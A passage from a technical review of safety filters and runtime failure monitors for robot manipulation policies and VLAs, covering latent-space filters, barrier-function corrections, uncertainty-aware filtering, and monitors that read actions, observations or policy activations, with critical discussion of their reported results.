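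For the hardware test, the team deliberately trained a diffusion policy to lift the bag by its closed end. The bag was sealed during the 100 demonstrations, so the policy learned a motion that would spill an open one. With an open bag, the robot spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost a single piece, and the other lost 24% of the bag's contents. The filter did not interfere with a second policy, trained to grasp the bag safely, which spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also corrected a person controlling the arm remotely. None of these tests used a VLA, but the rule would apply to any policy that proposes the same kind of actions.

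The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple instead of red, and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the transition model had learned how only one kind moves. They also acknowledge that errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function leave the filter without a formal guarantee.

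### Setting the constraint with an image

A filter trained to prevent spills cannot enforce a new rule, such as keeping chocolates out of one corner of the table, without further training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set the constraint at run time with an image of the unwanted outcome. It replaces the classifier's score with a measure of how different the current state is from that image.

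Comparing the world model's raw latent states works poorly because two images can look similar but differ in the detail that matters. AnySafe therefore trains a projector, a small network that keeps only the features relevant to failure. It then compares the projected states using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. During training, the filter treats randomly chosen images from its data as failures, so it learns to avoid many possible failures.

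AnySafe uses conformal calibration to set how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. The user supplies pairs of images that should match, and the calibration sets a threshold that recognizes a new such pair with a chosen probability, such as 90%. AnySafe applies the same threshold to its learned value function, but the guarantee covers only the comparison of two images.

In the car simulation, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, averaged over many different constraints, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. AnySafe classified 8% of unsafe states as safe with the projector and 48% without it.

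A person remotely controlled a real Franka arm to sweep chocolates across a table while the filter kept the chocolates out of the region shown in an image. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 such attempts with different constraints, and the chocolates came too close in less than 2% of the recorded states. They also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region. When an image showed the chocolates between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the new constraint, but none of the fixed filters did.

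The experiment tested less than the name suggests. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on object positions, using 300 labelled recordings, and assume that constraint images resemble those in the world model's data. The filter would probably not learn to avoid cracking glasses from a photograph of a cracked glass.

### From switching to smooth correction

Overriding the policy can prevent a spill and still leave the robot stuck. If the policy keeps trying to lift the bag by its closed end, the safety network keeps holding it down. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a correction like that of an ordinary control barrier function. Their filter, LatentCBF, executes the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

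Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·( Q(z, a_safe) − ε )

Here Q(z, a) is the estimated safety value after action a, a_safe is the safety network's action, and ε is a small allowance for errors. α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the safety margin that an action must preserve. For example, if α = 0.85, ε = 0.05 and the safest action scores 0.65, the filter allows any action that scores at least 0.56. It could reject a lift that scores 0.3 but let the robot slide the bag along the table.

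LatentCBF samples thousands of candidate actions and picks the closest acceptable one. It doesn't solve a quadratic program to find its correction, as AEGIS does, because Q is a neural network, which makes the inequality nonlinear. Scoring 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds because Q works directly from the current latent state. Running the world model for each candidate took 41 milliseconds for 10 candidates, and 50 candidates exceeded the graphics card's memory.

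This search works only if Q gives different scores to safer and riskier actions. An ordinary classifier makes that difficult, since its score stays high until the edge of the failure set and then drops abruptly. LatentCBF smooths the classifier with a gradient penalty. During training, it picks random points ẑ on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and adds to the training loss a multiple of

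( ‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β )²

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how steeply the score changes at ẑ, and β is the desired slope. If the two states are 10 units apart and β = 0.2, the penalty favours a score that falls by 2 steadily along the line between them. People still label images only as safe or failed and don't have to judge how close an image is to failure.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that the steepness of the value function is at most a constant times that of the classifier. They take this to show that a smooth value function requires a smooth classifier, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth classifier is sufficient, and only under a strict condition. With γ = 0.95, the distance between two nearby states may grow by at most about 5% per step, but small differences can grow much faster when a bag is about to tip. The experiments support the penalty better than the theorem does.

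The second change is that LatentCBF takes half of the practice sequences for learning Q from the task policy, because sequences from the safety network alone rarely include the actions that the policy will propose. Without the task policy's sequences, the robot spilled candy in 20% of runs of a scripted lift. The filter still needs nothing from inside the policy, but it now depends on which policy it protects, and a different VLA might require retraining.

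The table shows the results for a diffusion policy lifting the candy bag, as percentages of 60 runs from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smooth, without gradient penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smooth, with gradient penalty | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the one with the gradient penalty turned would-be spills into successful runs. From one starting position it still stalled in 60% of runs, partly because its corrections sometimes moved the arm to positions unlike those in the policy's training data. Ordinary barrier filters also push the arm into such positions.

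In a car simulation, the gradient penalty reduced the largest jumps in the classifier's score by 86%. The average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter that used the same smooth classifier, and about 27% smaller than with the original switching filter.

### Rejecting what the world model does not know

A world model produces a prediction even for situations far outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that is missing from the data. In the model's prediction, the car jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions would rate driving into the region as harmless.

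The filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, as the entropy (spread) of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. u is large when each network predicts a narrow range of outcomes but the ranges differ. It is zero when all the networks predict the same range, even a wide one, so randomness that the networks have learned to predict does not raise u.

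UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score in the Bellman equation with

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the highest acceptable disagreement. Exceeding ε therefore counts as a failure, just like a spill, and the safety network learns to steer back toward familiar situations before the disagreement gets that high.

The measure has to cover the action as well as the latent state, because the state after an impossible jump can look normal. In one test, the filters had to infer a dangerous region from its absence in the training data. UNISafe recognized 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar.

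In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original Latent Safety Filter, and 20% with UNISafe. Safe successes rose from 58% without a filter to 68% with the original and 72% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter. With a simpler measure of disagreement, which did not separate ignorance from randomness, slightly fewer runs failed (18%), but 28% were left unfinished. On a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe let a person tilt and remove blocks carefully, and intervened when the motion became erratic.

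Seo and colleagues calibrate ε on familiar recordings, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not new situations that the filter misses. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead proposes using observations during operation to estimate the world model's prediction error and adjust the safety value. This could reveal a confident mistake, such as a wrong prediction for a stiffer bag, but only once the error starts to appear in the observations.

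### Hazards that the camera does not reveal

Even with plenty of data, a filter can only distinguish situations that its encoder represents differently. If a safe pan and an overheated one produce the same latent state, any filter that uses that state must treat them alike. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C.

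The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. It often intervened early enough, but left the pan on the hotplate because the safety network had not learned that lifting it would help.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose a way to detect the problem before deployment. They train a probe to predict from an encoded image whether the wax is overheated, and use it to estimate

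[ H(Y) − H(Y | X) ] / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image X. The result is 0 for a useless image and 1 for one that settles the question. It was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared. The probe's accuracy on colour images was 87%, which sounds adequate, but most frames were safe, and averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe frames gave only 63%.

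Training with an infrared camera can partly make up for not having one during operation. The team trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images too. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had apparently learned how to respond but could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras.

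The second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether a tilted bottle is about to cause one. With only the colour camera, the world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action chunks that then caused a spill. After adding a touch sensor to the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

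The team then used conformal calibration to choose a stricter threshold. They calibrated on 50 recorded spills instead of successes, so the guarantee limits the share of failures the filter misses to about 12%. With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of trials. With an empty one, the filter with touch allowed the pouring motion in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. The camera-only filter had become safer mainly by blocking most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

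*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis, applied the method to the walking commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid and also found that sensors made a large difference. In simulation, the robot collided with a bin in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter using a camera, 20% with a laser scanner, and 18% with both. These filters learned their value functions without a world model. Adding one changed the three filtered rates to 27%, 23% and 19%, so it helped slightly with the camera alone but not when the scanner was used.

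The gap was larger when Li moved the filters to the real robot before retraining them on real data. In 10 arrangements of start, goal and bin, the robot collided 8 times using the camera filter, 3 times using the scanner and twice using both. Ten runs are too few to tell the last two results apart, but the camera filter was clearly worse.

### Measuring forced caution

A world model's encoder may discard a hazard that a sensor recorded, because the model learns to predict future latent states and can do this well without encoding an obstacle that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result.

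Recorded pairs of latent states and actions are divided into cells of similar pairs. The overlap is the share of safe pairs whose cell also contains a hazardous one. For example, suppose one cell holds 60 safe pairs and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe pairs and 5 hazards, and a third holds 10 safe pairs and 15 hazards. The overlap is 40 out of 100, or 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to stop every hazard, which means refusing their 40 safe pairs too. The same reasoning proves that the overlap is the minimum share of safe actions such a filter must refuse if it is to stop every hazard.

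The team used this measure to compare three ways to use safety labels. The first design trained a classifier on top of a finished world model, the second added the labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. The team tested them in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball toward a goal with a block somewhere in the way. They used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards as safe.

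| Where the labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97 | 30 | 15 | 39 |
| World model's training | 94–96 | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate encoder | 44–46 | 16 | 3 | 72 |

The filter with the separate encoder was the least cautious and the best at detecting the block. To confirm why, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The classifier on the finished world model gave both scenes the same label in all 600 pairs, although the block was visible in the images. The filter with the separate encoder labeled both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

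The first filter's 15% shows a limitation of conformal guarantees. That filter missed about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but a much larger share of those caused by the block. Most hazards in the data involved the walls, so good performance on those kept the overall rate low. A kitchen robot's filter could similarly meet an overall limit on missed hazards while missing most of those that involve glass.

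Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts to 1% or less, largely because they stopped the planner in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

The overlap does not predict how many safe actions a trained filter refuses, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. On the finished world model, the overlap was 96%, but the filter refused only 30% of safe actions. Information only partly explains the separate encoder's advantage. When the same type of classifier was given the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. The labels probably also made that encoder's latent states easier to classify.

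The comparison covers one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, but it could not measure the wax's temperature from a colour image. The 2% limit applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions that a planner chooses.

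## Detecting failure from observations and actions alone

The Latent Safety Filter for the candy bag needed 1,300 recordings, 150 of them spills. A monitor that is easier to build can watch the policy's input images and output actions and raise an alarm when either looks abnormal. Most of these monitors learn only from successful runs, and the simplest need no trained network. Most only raise an alarm, so the robot still needs a fallback such as a protective stop. Their developers have tested them on detecting task failure, which only partly overlaps with harm.

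### Scoring a stream of actions

SafeContract, the toolkit behind Gupta's study of how policies fail, reads nothing but the policy's actions and adds less than 13 microseconds per step. It gives every joint a permitted range and a speed limit, which it sets from demonstrations. It logs each violation and can clip the command. It also scores whole episodes in several ways, including these four:

- The reversal rate is the share of steps at which a joint or coordinate switches direction.
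- Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, averaged over the episode as a root mean square.
- Velocity violations are steps that exceed the speed limit.
- Stalling is a run of consecutive steps in which the robot barely moves.

Gupta defines a reversal as a change in the action's sign. In one of the two test tasks, the actions are target positions in pixels between 0 and 512, which never change sign, so the definition makes sense there only if it refers to the difference between consecutive targets.

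Suppose a policy outputs the horizontal targets 100, 110, 118, 112, 120, 119 and 127. The steps between them are +10, +8, −6, +8, −1 and +8. These steps form five neighbouring pairs, and the sign changes in four of them, so the reversal rate is 80%. If the vertical coordinate rises steadily, it adds five pairs without a reversal, which lowers the overall rate to 40%. A smooth approach such as 100, 110, 118, 124, 128, 130 and 131 has a reversal rate of zero.

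Jerk also differs between the two horizontal sequences. Taking differences three times gives a root mean square of about 21 for the hesitant one and 0.5 for the smooth one. The speed check flags neither, because the largest step in either is 10 pixels and Gupta's limit was 30. The reversal rate doesn't depend on step size, so the 1-pixel step backwards counts as much as the 6-pixel one. A robot that trembles slightly in one place could score as high as one that swings back and forth.

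### Which scores predicted failure

Gupta ran 450 simulated episodes without clipping. VQ-BeT, which outputs tokens, and Diffusion Policy each had to push a block to a target in 200 episodes. ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks, had to transfer a cube with two arms in 50 episodes. The table shows the AUROC of each score for separating failures from successes, based on 100 episodes each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT.

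| Score | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Reversals were the best predictor of failure for every policy. Velocity violations predicted failure weakly for VQ-BeT and at close to chance for ACT. For Diffusion Policy, episodes with more velocity violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to successful episodes containing larger, more confident movements.

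The stalling results do not fit Gupta's description of Diffusion Policy as failing with smooth but stalled motion. The policy failed 84 of its 200 episodes but produced only 117 stalled steps across all 200, an average of less than one per episode. Its stall score also predicted failure no better than chance. The pattern for jerk is clearer, but only the first two columns compare policy types fairly, because ACT had a different task.

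These AUROCs also rely partly on hindsight, because each score covers the whole episode, including what the robot did after it had gone wrong. A high reversal rate may partly reflect a policy moving the arm back and forth beside a block it has already pushed out of reach. A live monitor can use only the actions so far, and Gupta gives no detection times or false-alarm rates for the reversal score.

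Although velocity was a weak predictor of failure, a speed limit still makes impacts less harmful. The study also suggests that such a limit reduces success on the pushing task only slightly. SafeContract corrected 1,847 violations by VQ-BeT, which succeeded in 54.5% of episodes with the corrections and 56.5% without them. ACT succeeded in 56% with corrections and 62% without. Gupta reports no significant loss, but with only 50 episodes in each condition, the ACT result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 25 percentage points.

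### The same signals on larger policies

None of the study's three policies takes a language instruction, even though its title refers to VLAs. The largest has 262 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) provide an indirect test on real VLAs. They ran π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA 500 times each on long simulated tasks, combined the size of the actions and the disagreement between successive outputs into one score, and trained a small network to predict that score from the policy's activations.

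Used alone as a failure detector, this network had an average AUROC of 0.76 on π0-FAST but only 0.36 on π0 and OpenVLA. An AUROC below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to get lower failure scores than successful ones. The different ways the policies failed may explain these results. π0-FAST often swung its arm widely, which raises the score. OpenVLA often almost stopped moving, and π0 repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, so their failures could look steady and consistent.

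This is a problem for Gupta's advice to monitor jerk and reversals in token-based policies, which Gupta had not tested on a VLA. OpenVLA and π0-FAST both output tokens, but one tends to stop and the other to swing, so the type of output alone does not determine which alarm a policy needs.

A monitor can instead learn from labelled runs how the signals relate to failure for a particular policy. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes ActProbe, which uses the size and consistency of the actions together with the instruction. Ma and colleagues tested it on tasks outside its training data, where its AUROC was 0.70 on π0 and 0.59 on OpenVLA. Learning from labelled runs avoids the reversed ranking, but it requires examples of failure, and ActProbe still misranks many runs.

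### Comparing one plan with the next

A change in a policy's plan can also indicate indecision. When π0.5 plans 50 actions and executes 25, the unused half of one chunk covers the same half-second as the first half of the next. If the two halves disagree, the policy has changed its plan.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel, which is based on this overlap. Its first detector, STAC, samples a batch of chunks each time and measures the statistical distance D between successive batches. Comparing two single chunks would cause false alarms, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample a left turn and then a right turn when nothing is wrong. D is close to zero if both batches split evenly between left and right, but large if most of the first batch goes left and most of the second goes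 right.

STAC adds up these distances as the run proceeds:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

Here D_j compares the latest batch with the one before it, using only the actions that both cover. The distances are never negative, so η never falls and its final value is its highest. Conformal calibration therefore needs only the final η of each successful run. Sentinel sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

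The second detector looks for robots that act consistently but make no progress. It prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, given a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time, and the time limit. The model, GPT-4o in most tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. When given a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

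Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies. In a simulated task where two mobile robots closed a box, failures were mostly erratic, and STAC detected 99% of them while raising false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In tests where the policies mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, though so few failures are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

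Agia and colleagues accept the slow second detector because they expect erratic behaviour to be urgent and lack of progress not to be. That is reasonable when a robot has stopped in front of a box, but less so when it could harm someone. If a robot carried a knife smoothly and consistently toward a person, STAC would have no erratic behaviour to detect, and the other detector would take 14 seconds.

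Sampling many chunks also takes a lot of computation for a VLA. A version that needs less computation compares only the chunk that the robot will execute with the previous one. In tests by Ma and colleagues, this version of STAC had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.64 on two sets of tasks with π0, and 0.84 and 0.73 with π0-FAST. It did not apply to OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlap to compare. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents another single-chunk check, which the next section compares with the other monitors on π0.5.

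### Learning what successful observations look like

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method developed at the Toyota Research Institute that uses mainly the robot's observations. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a flow network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. A flow policy does roughly the reverse, turning noise into actions.

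If a new observation resembles the training data, the network's output Z should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The score is ‖Z‖², the sum of the squares of the numbers in Z. If Z has 100 numbers, a familiar observation should score about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A score of 200 would show that the observation is very unlike those in the successful runs.

The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally score higher than others. FAIL-Detect takes the mean score of successful runs at each moment and adds a margin from conformal calibration. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run has a chosen probability of staying below the threshold throughout.

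Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including STAC and logpZO, on four simulated tasks. In half the tests, the camera moved up by 10 centimetres partway through the run. logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks. STAC was too slow for the team's real robots, and in simulation its alarms usually came after an average successful run would have finished.

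Accuracy was still modest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a monitor detects and the share of successes that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Any one score chosen in advance would do somewhat worse. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

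### Requiring two warnings at once

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations and policy uncertainty occur together. It requires both because unfamiliar observations do not always cause failure, and a policy can briefly be uncertain in a run that succeeds.

FIPER measures novelty with two small networks that take their input from the policy's own image encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, so FIPER uses the distance between them as the novelty score. Because it needs the encoder's output, FIPER is not strictly a black-box monitor.

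To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and computes their entropy. It divides the range of each action value into bins and measures how evenly the samples spread over them. Variance would be misleading here because it can be high even when the policy has only two clear plans. Suppose four of eight chunks put the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and the other four put it 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight positions are instead spread evenly from −7 to +7 centimetres, the policy may steer straight into the obstacle, yet the variance falls to 21 square centimetres. The entropy rises to 3 bits with bins 2 centimetres wide.

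FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so one odd image does not set off the alarm. STAC adds up its score over the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that such a total detects failed runs mainly because they last longer.

The team tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, using single-task diffusion and flow policies. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with detection time as a share of the maximum episode length.

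| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes left alone | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both warnings | Calibrated at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Either warning | Calibrated on whole runs | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

The paper's main results use the second row, where FIPER's balanced accuracy is 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. But FIPER stopped about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. The proof that its false-alarm rate is limited applies only to thresholds calibrated on whole runs. The first row uses such thresholds, yet 16% of successful runs set off the alarm, above the team's target of 1% to 10%. A likely reason is that the tests included successful runs in altered scenes, while the proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The team also chose each method's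 window length and threshold type based on results from these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

Requiring both warnings reduces interruptions, but the monitor then misses a failure if either warning is absent. Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm on either warning when a failure could endanger people. In their tests, this rule would have interrupted more than half of the successful runs.

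### Why novelty is not danger

Novelty measures how much a situation differs from the training data, not how likely the policy is to fail. In Sentinel's box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared the images with those from earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every one of those successes.

FAIL-Detect had similar trouble with real towels. When the towel started out crumpled, or was green instead of white or grey, most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting accounts for the change, but a household robot would then need to collect such runs in each new home before its monitor was reliable. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures because the robot's movements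 were slow and jerky. That may be a fair judgement of quality, but it would not justify alarms caused by the towel's colour.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) altered OpenVLA's camera images while keeping the simulated tasks the same. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut success from 57 to 17 of 100 episodes. With the colours changed, the policy succeeded in all 100 episodes. Both changes make the images unfamiliar, but only the rectangle reduced success. The colour result is surprising because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images, so something other than the colours may have differed between the runs.

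Mahato and Ren also tested whether variation in OpenVLA's actions could predict failure. They made small random changes to each image and measured how much the actions varied in response. Within failed runs with the black rectangle, this measure identified the steps just before failure with an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than chance. If FIPER's measure of action uncertainty did no better on OpenVLA, requiring both an image warning and an action warning could suppress a correct alarm about the image.

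Failures can also occur in familiar scenes. In *OGAM* (2026), four VLAs succeeded with all ten original instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing the task, scene or starting position lowered success to 48% for OpenVLA and 92% for π0.5. A novelty detector that uses only images would have had nothing new to detect at the start of these runs.

Novelty is even weaker evidence of physical harm. If the people who recorded the demonstrations often had their hands near the gripper, a hand there is familiar and gets a low novelty score, while a new tablecloth gets a high one. Novelty is better evidence that learned components may be unreliable. UNISafe used it this way, steering the robot back toward situations its world model could predict.

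### A smooth reach for the wrong object

Suppose a cup and a knife lie side by side, someone says "hand me the cup", and the robot smoothly picks up the knife. The same movements would be correct if the instruction had been "hand me the knife". A score computed only from actions is the same in both runs, so no threshold can flag one without flagging the other. If every failure had a matching success, any such score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

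Adding the camera images would not solve the problem, because the scene is the same in both runs. Adding the instruction without the images, as ActProbe does, would not solve it either, because the monitor would have no information about where each object is. Gupta acknowledges this limit and says correctness depends on the action, the observation and the instruction together. Seligmann and colleagues report a similar gap in their monitor, which also uses the policy's internal features. It can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone around people.

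The same argument applies to collisions. A sequence of actions that moves the gripper through empty air in one run can move it into someone's hand in another, so an action monitor cannot replace a distance sensor or a barrier filter.

To detect that a robot has chosen the wrong object, a monitor has to match the instruction to the objects on the table. Of the monitors described here, only Sentinel's vision-language model receives all the inputs needed for this. It takes 14 seconds to respond, so its alarm could easily come after the robot had handed over the knife.

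## Predicting failure from the policy's activations

A VLA combines its instruction with camera images and joint positions each time it plans, so its activations may contain signs of failure that a score computed from actions alone would miss. Reading them takes little extra compute because the policy already produces them. Monitors that read activations differ mainly in their training data. SAFE needs both successful and failed runs, while the progress probe built by Bhardwaj and colleagues needs only successful ones.

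### A classifier trained on successes and failures

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) ran the token policy π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and projected its final-layer activations into two dimensions. Activations from failing runs clustered in one region, regardless of the task. In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE condenses the final-layer activations at each step into one list of numbers, e. In the simpler version, SAFE-MLP, a two-layer network g rates each list, and the monitor adds up the ratings:

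s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The function σ keeps each rating between 0 and 1, so s_t lies between 0 and t. Training pushes s_t toward t at every step of a failed run and toward 0 at every step of a successful one. Someone has to label each run as a success or a failure, but doesn't have to mark when a failed run went wrong. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

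SAFE-MLP's total also rises during successful runs, so the threshold has to rise with it. Like FAIL-Detect, SAFE sets the threshold at each moment to the mean score of successful runs plus a conformal margin. For example, if each normal step adds 0.1, each suspicious step adds 0.8 and the margin is 4, a run that goes wrong after 50 normal steps rises another 0.7 above the mean with each suspicious step and triggers the alarm at the sixth.

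The table gives AUROCs for tasks the monitor trained on and for new tasks. The last column shows a simpler score, which measures whether a new activation lies closer to stored activations from failed training runs or to those from successful ones.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | Distance score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
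| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The trained network usually predicts failure modestly better than plain distances do. Uncertainty in the policy's token probabilities was a much weaker predictor, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on new simulated tasks.

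The real-robot result is the least encouraging. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE-MLP was not far above chance on the held-out tasks. The map for the real robot also showed no clear failure region, which they attribute to the greater variety of tasks.

The conformal guarantee is also weaker on new tasks, because the threshold was calibrated on familiar ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

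### Failed runs last longer

LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut all runs of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC.

Early alarms can also be misleading. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. Gu and colleagues describe this as forecasting. The monitor may have detected layouts or tasks on which the policy often fails. That would be useful for deciding whether to start, but it is little evidence that the monitor can detect a mistake during the task, such as a dropped pot.

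*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares its activation monitor with a timer that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. The monitor raised its alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began and the timer 49 to 158 steps after, so the activations provided information beyond elapsed time.

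### A linear readout of the time remaining

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the need for failures because a successful run supplies its own labels. If the robot succeeds after T steps, the share of the run that remains at step t is

ζ_t = 1 − t/T

The team averages the backbone activations of π0.5 over all tokens in one layer to obtain a list of numbers z, and fits a linear probe that predicts this share:

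ζ̂_t = w·z_t + b

The fitted values are the weights w and the constant b, about 2,000 numbers in all. During operation, the monitor compares the prediction with the usual schedule. If successful runs last μ_T steps on average, the score is

s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ_T)

A positive score means the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold δ.

In a hypothetical run with μ_T = 200 and δ = 0.15, the gripper misses a cup at step 100, and the robot keeps trying to grasp it.

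| Step | Expected share remaining | Probe's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 120 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 132 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 (alarm) |

Once the robot stops making progress, the score rises by 1/μ_T per step. If the robot was on schedule, the alarm goes off after about δ·μ_T steps, which is 30 here. If it was ahead by 0.10, the alarm would go off after about 50 steps. If the robot dropped an object and the probe's estimate jumped back to 0.80, the alarm could go off sooner.

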